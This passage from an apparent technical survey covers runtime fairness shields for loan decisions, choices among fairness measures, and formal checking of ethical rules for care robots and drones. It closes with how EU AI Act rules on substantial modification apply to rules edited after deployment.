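3. It averages these costs according to how likely each kind of applicant is, then repeats the calculation for the decision before.

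An infinite penalty for ending outside the limit rules out every strategy that could do so. The calculation uses only four counts (the number of applications and acceptances in each group), so computing a shield for 100 decisions takes about a second.

The shield also needs the probability of each kind of applicant. If the population changes, these probabilities become outdated and the shield may reverse more decisions than necessary, but the gap will still end within the limit. Few other guarantees in this field hold up as well when the environment changes.

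The team tested shields on four standard datasets with five ways of training the classifier and limits from 0.05 to 0.20. Without a shield, 44% of the batches broke the limit on the gap in acceptance rates, compared with none when a shield was used. At a limit of 0.10, the average loss of accuracy ranged from zero to about 9%.

The team also tested equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance, such as applicants who would repay. Using a shield cut the share of batches that broke the limit from 65% to zero, but the average loss of accuracy ranged from about 2% to 60%. Cano and colleagues describe the loss as small in most cases, which fits the first measure much better than equal opportunity.

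Some of the violations without a shield were probably due to chance. If a classifier accepts every applicant with probability one half, and 50 people from each group apply, the observed gap in acceptance rates will exceed 0.10 in about 27% of batches. In those batches the shield will reverse decisions by an unbiased classifier, because it controls outcomes rather than the probability of acceptance.

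Decisions that are fair in each batch can still be unfair in total. Suppose a bank rejects every applicant in the first year, 1 from group A and 99 from group B, and accepts every applicant in the second, 99 from A and 1 from B. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each year, but over the two years the bank has accepted 99% of A and 1% of B. In tests over ten periods, reusing the same shield kept the running gap within the limit in about 96% of cases. Recomputing the shield each period to account for earlier decisions raised this to 100%. The recomputed shield can also stop intervening if too few people from one group apply, because it may then be impossible to guarantee the limit.

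### What the next applicant is owed

An obvious objection to correcting a running total is that it can make one person's result depend on decisions about others. Suppose the gap between the acceptance rates of groups A and B is limited to 0.10, and one decision remains in a batch of 100. The bank has accepted 31 of 50 people from A (62%) and 25 of 49 from B, and the last applicant is from B. Rejecting her would leave B at 50%, a gap of 0.12, so the shield has to accept her even if the classifier recommends rejection. If the bank had accepted two more people from B earlier, the shield could have allowed the same application to be rejected.

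The order of applicants can also distort decisions about a whole group. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants come from A and the last might come from B. A single applicant from B would make B's acceptance rate either 0% or 100%. To guarantee that the two groups' rates differ by no more than 0.10, the shield must accept at most 9 or at least 90 of the applicants from A, however many deserved acceptance. Cano and colleagues show that a strict enough limit forces the shield to accept or reject everyone from A, though they expect such extreme orders to be rare.

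Designers can reduce the harm by setting a higher penalty for reversing confident recommendations, so that the shield mostly changes borderline cases. The team suggests this but used constant penalties in its experiments. Near the end of a batch, higher penalties may not help, because missing the limit carries an infinite penalty, which outweighs any finite one.

The 2025 paper by Cano and colleagues mentions a gentler option, in which each group has its own acceptance threshold. If the thresholds stay fixed, the order of applicants no longer affects decisions. But two people with the same credit score may still get different decisions if they belong to different groups, and the observed gap can still exceed the limit by chance. Designers have to decide whether guaranteeing that the gap stays within the limit is worth treating similar applicants differently depending on when they apply. That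 may be justified for a legal quota, but less so when the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

### Choosing the measure

A monitor can estimate a measure of fairness very precisely without showing that it is the right one. Suppose each group has 100 members, all of whom apply for a loan, and that 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay. Consider two policies for a bank that can predict this perfectly:

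| Policy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap among people who would repay | Change in the gap between average credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone who would repay | 0.20 in favour of A | 0 | 0.2 points in favour of A |
| Accept 50 people from each group, likely repayers first | 0 | 0.17 in favour of B | 0.2 points in favour of A |

The first policy is fair by the equal opportunity criterion and the second by demographic parity. Under the scoring rule from the lending simulation, both move the average scores apart by the same amount. People could still disagree about which policy is fair, even if three monitors reported all these figures correctly.

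Even the choice between using a difference or a ratio matters. If a bank accepts 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference is only 0.01, well within a limit of 0.10. But the ratio of the two rates is 2, meaning that members of the first group are twice as likely to get a loan. Henzinger and colleagues include both forms in their 2025 paper and leave the relative merits of fairness measures to other research.

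The choice of fairness measure also affects what the monitor has to observe. For demographic parity, it needs only each applicant's group and the bank's decision. For equal opportunity, it also needs data on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Cano and colleagues note that the classical setting assumes this becomes known whatever the bank decides, but a real bank cannot observe whether someone it rejected would have repaid.

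## Changing the rules during operation

A bank can adopt demographic parity for its loans one year and equal opportunity the next, and an elderly woman can decide that her son should stop hearing about her trips to the shops. The old rules can become wrong even if the loans and the trips stay the same. Engineers who expect such changes need a way to check each revision, and they have to decide what the system does with duties that are unfinished when the new rules take effect.

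### Fixed limits and negotiable preferences

Autili and colleagues use the distinction between hard and soft ethics to decide what people may revise. The limits set by hard ethics stay fixed, but people's preferences within those limits become "runtime requirements", which the system collects, applies and revises while it operates.

For example, people could revise how often a wildlife drone flies and how detailed its images are near houses. More frequent flights produce better data, but they may disturb more animals and intrude more on residents. The conservation agency, the residents and the operator may each want a different balance, and some conflicts appear only later, such as when a community event takes place under the flight path.

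Designers therefore cannot settle the right balance in advance. Autili and colleagues want them to write "ethical meta-requirements" instead. These specify how the drone obtains preferences, takes account of feedback, detects conflicts, and keeps the result within the hard limits. The architecture has "empty slots" for the preferences themselves.

Autili and colleagues want the system to negotiate on behalf of people who disagree. Software already negotiates, but mostly over prices, where everything can be converted into money. Here the parties would have to trade privacy against wildlife without reducing both to a single score. The procedure also raises ethical questions, such as who takes part and who represents those who cannot. For example, a walker who appears in the drone's footage has had no say in how detailed it is. The paper offers a research agenda and no concrete solution. One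 of its open questions is how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it.

Autili and colleagues acknowledge that a negotiated preference may have no precise condition to check, which makes verification difficult. For example, "Do not disturb the birds too much" does not specify when a monitor should raise an alarm. Two people can watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone complied. Collecting more data would not settle this, because they disagree about what the requirement means.

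Engineers can still prove that every possible outcome of a negotiation respects the hard limits, even though this objection seems to rule out proving that the outcome is ethically right. Suppose the law requires drones to stay at least 50 metres from nesting birds, and the parties may agree on any distance p. If the drone always keeps the larger of 50 and p, engineers can prove □(distance ≥ 50) without knowing p in advance. They can also prove facts about the procedure, such as that p never changes without a record of who requested the change. Once the parties settle on 120 metres, a monitor can check that the drone keeps that distance, but not whether it was a fair compromise. Where the law sets no minimum distance, the proof about hard limits doesn't cover how close the drone may come to the birds.

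Another option is to leave the decision with the user, as *Values@Runtime* does (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023). De Sanctis and colleagues describe it as a framework that uses the same four-step loop as their own enforcer, but helps people compare their choices with their personal values, detects mismatches and recommends alternatives. Its example is a shopping basket tool. Vague preferences do less damage here, because a shopper can ignore a bad recommendation. But somebody lying on the floor may be unable to consider recommendations, so a care robot still needs rules it can act on.

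### Checking an edited ruleset

After an edit, engineers can re-run a model checker on a property that matters, as the JUNO team did with evacuation. They can also check whether the rules still fit together, which requires nobody to think of a scenario. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate SLEEC rules into logic, and a solver then searches for a sequence of timed events that would reveal a fault. Some of their examples concern a robot that helps people dress. In simplified form, for a user who is already dressed, they look like this:

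| Fault | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Send an opening signal on request. Open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. | The first rule adds nothing to the other two |
| Vacuous conflict | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Do not open them within 40 minutes of a request. | Any request forces the robot to break a rule |
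| Restrictiveness | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall. Leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. | The robot must leave after 25 minutes at most, although people want it to stay for 30 |

The method also checks for situational conflicts, which arise only in some circumstances, and for insufficiency, where the robot can obey every rule and still do something people wanted to prevent.

A vacuous conflict makes a rule useless because the robot can never follow it without breaking another. A rule can also be useless because its conditions are never all true at once, so it never applies. De Sanctis and colleagues check for this second fault before they load a model. Both faults are easy to miss after an edit because the rule is still in the document and appears to protect somebody.

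Redundant rules are worth reporting but not always worth deleting, because they can start to matter when other rules change. Suppose an engineer deletes the 30-minute curtain rule because the other two imply it. A year later, somebody extends the limit in the signal rule from 20 minutes to 40. The robot may now take 40 minutes to open the curtains, although nobody decided to give up the 30-minute limit. Keeping the redundant rule would have preserved that limit.

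### From rules to a timed model

Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, go further and compare the rules with the robot's design. Their toolkit works like this:

1. Stakeholders and engineers list the events that can occur, such as "sound the alarm", and the measures that the robot can read at any time, such as the temperature. They then write the rules in a restricted form of English.
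2. The toolkit turns each rule into a process, a small model that waits for the rule's trigger, allows the required response, and then waits again. The modelling language, tock-CSP, represents time by a special event called "tock", which might stand for one second.
3. For each pair of rules that share an event, a model checker runs the two processes side by side and looks for a point at which they can no longer make progress.
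4. If the pair has no conflict, the model checker tests whether one rule makes the other redundant.
5. It then compares a model of the robot's design with each rule. The design conforms if every run it can produce is one that the rule allows.

The 2023 preprint and the journal version of 2025 apply this to a dressing robot and to the firefighting drone that sounds an alarm when its camera starts. Two of the drone's rules produce a small conflict:

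- After sounding the alarm, the drone must not fly home for five minutes, because the operators may be there and the noise would disturb them.
- If the battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, the drone must fly home within one minute.

Each rule is reasonable alone. The model checker found a run in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the minute is up and the drone has to leave, but the ban stays in force for more than four more minutes.

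In that run, the drone could have obeyed both rules by leaving during the first 13 seconds. If the alarm sounds before the battery warning, the drone may not have that chance. The ban lasts 300 seconds and the battery rule allows 60, so the drone can't obey both if the warning comes in the first 240 seconds after the alarm. People then have to choose between noise near the operators and a drone that may run out of power in the air.

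Experts wrote four rules for the dressing robot. Only two shared an event, calling support, so the toolkit checked one pair and found no conflict or redundancy. The design conformed to three of the rules but broke the fourth, which requires the robot to give the user two minutes to agree to another attempt after dressing breaks down before it may call support. An engineer had separately required the robot to call support within one minute of a fall if the user consents. In the counterexample, a user falls and dressing also breaks down, so the design requires a call while the rule forbids one.

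Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest either relaxing the one-minute deadline or treating "call support after a fall" and "call support about dressing" as separate events. The second option seems much better, because a person on the floor should not have to wait while the robot offers to try the sleeve again. The conflict arose only because both kinds of call had the same name in the model.

### Two tools, two meanings of "unless"

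If one tool checks the rules and another enforces them, the two may interpret the same rule differently. If several exceptions to a rule hold, the toolkit's translation applies the last one. SLEEC@run.time, the enforcer for the rehabilitation robot, uses the nested reading, which considers an exception only if all the earlier ones hold.

For the woman with the sore knee, the robot would alert a nurse under the toolkit's reading of rule S2 but show her the next exercise under the enforcer's. If engineers checked S2 with the toolkit and then loaded it into the enforcer, their evidence would be about a different rule from the one the robot followed, even though the wording was the same. A team that uses both tools would need to compare the obligations they produce in the same cases, including cases where a later exception holds and an earlier one does not.

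### Conflicts among more than two rules

Checking rules in pairs keeps the work manageable. Even 39 rules make only 741 pairs, and the toolkit can skip any pair with no event in common. But some conflicts involve three rules. Suppose that a care home adds these at different times:

- After a fall, alert the nurse within five minutes, otherwise call the daughter within the next five.
- Do not alert the nurse at night.
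- Do not call the daughter at night.

The robot can obey any two of these rules, but not all three after a fall at night. Feng and colleagues examine the whole ruleset at once and treat a fallback as compulsory when nothing else is left, so their method should find this conflict. But it does not find every situational conflict, because it looks only for cases where other rules already block a response when the trigger occurs.

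They tried the method on nine case studies with 233 rules and reported 62 faults, or about one for every four rules. Eight of the paper's co-authors, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, wrote the rules but had not developed the method. Only one of the nine systems was in use, and the others were designs or prototypes. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 faults for what appears to be the same 233 rules and does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure means about one fault for every six rules, so an edited ruleset needs checking.

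LEGOS-SLEEC puts these checks into an editor that people without technical training can use. To explain a conflict, an earlier version listed the value of every measure at every moment, and the case studies averaged 25 measures. The new version shows only the measures in the conflicting rules. When a ruleset is insufficient, it also lists the rules that mention the relevant events.

A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tested both versions, using each on different case studies. All four were faster with the new one. The average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by about 43%, and the time to deal with an insufficient ruleset by about 52%. A test with four people is weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The doctor resolved one conflict faster with the old version than two of the others did with the new one. The new editor also completes words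 automatically, which saves time regardless of how good the explanation is.

The researchers recorded how long each repair took but reported no assessment of its quality. This is a serious omission for ethical rules, because the quickest way to remove a conflict is often to delete one of the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC does not yet suggest repairs, but Kolyakov and colleagues plan to add this feature. *SLEECin-FRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) brings SLEEC rules into FRET, an existing tool for formalising and managing requirements.

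### Switching from the old rules to the new

De Sanctis and colleagues designed SLEEC@run.time so that engineers can replace its rules while it operates. They revise the rules, translate them into a new model and upload it to the server that runs the enforcer's model. The robot's own program stays the same.

A proof about either the old rules or the new ones covers only runs in which those rules apply throughout. Even if both rulesets have passed every check, neither proof covers a run that begins under one and ends under the other.

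Suppose the old rule requires the robot to alert a nurse within five minutes of a fall, and the new one requires it to alert the daughter instead. Somebody falls at 10:00, and the new rule replaces the old one at 10:03. The robot has not broken the old rule, because its deadline was 10:05. If the new rule responds to the event of falling, as rules in the toolkit do, it will apply only from the next fall. The robot can therefore fail to alert anyone about this fall without breaking any rule that was in force.

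SLEEC@run.time would probably avoid the worst of this, because it keeps testing whether conditions hold. If the condition is "the person is on the floor", the new rule applies at 10:03. But if the five minutes restart then, the daughter may hear nothing until 10:08.

To find such failures, engineers could build a model that contains both rulesets and can switch between them at any moment. They could then check a property of the whole run, such as "within five minutes of a fall, the robot alerts the nurse or the daughter". The model checker would return the run with the switch at 10:03, and the engineers could make the enforcer carry over unfinished duties. De Sanctis and colleagues do not say what happens to unfinished duties when a new model arrives.

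They say that a robot must be in a "quiescent" state before its behaviour changes, meaning an operationally stable state in which the change is safe. This should prevent a dressing robot from changing its behaviour while somebody's arm is halfway into a sleeve. It would not necessarily help after someone falls, because a robot can be standing still when it has yet to call for help. Engineers would have to treat unfinished duties as a reason to delay the change.

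Waiting to apply a new rule can also be wrong. If a patient withdraws consent while the robot is sending her data, the transfer should stop at once. A sensible default would be to apply new prohibitions immediately and keep old duties until the robot has fulfilled or replaced them. These two policies can conflict. Suppose the elderly woman is on her way out when she tells the robot to stop informing her son. The old rule still requires the robot to follow her or inform someone, so it can follow her. But if it cannot manage the front steps and has nobody else to inform, it cannot both respect her wish and fulfil the old duty. Designers have to decide beforehand which takes priority.

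None of the three questions in the evaluation of SLEEC@run.time was about changing the rules during a run. The team uploaded many rulesets of different sizes, but loaded each one before its tests began. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to a patient who is waiting for help when the rules change.

### What EU law requires after a change

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same user (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

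Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. This provision may not apply when a person edits a rule, because the system did not learn the change. But the general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes that the provider planned for. A provider could therefore specify which settings people may change, within what range, and which checks each edit must pass.

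This is close to the meta-requirements that Autili and colleagues propose. If the assessment covered deadlines of one to five minutes for alerting a nurse, changing the deadline from five minutes to three would probably not be a substantial modification. Removing the alert probably would be, unless the provider had planned for that too. It is less clear whether "the system will negotiate with the people affected" would count as a planned change, since it leaves open what the system will do afterwards. Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification generally takes on the provider's duties.

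Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, following a plan in the technical documentation, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies. Some of this data could come from a runtime monitor's logs and from the records that Autili and colleagues want kept of every revision and the reasons for it. But a provider could not learn from a log of violations that people no longer agree with a rule the robot always obeys, and would have to ask them.

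These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which may include some care robots. Outside the public sector, a system already on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A large enough update could therefore bring an older robot under these rules for the first time.
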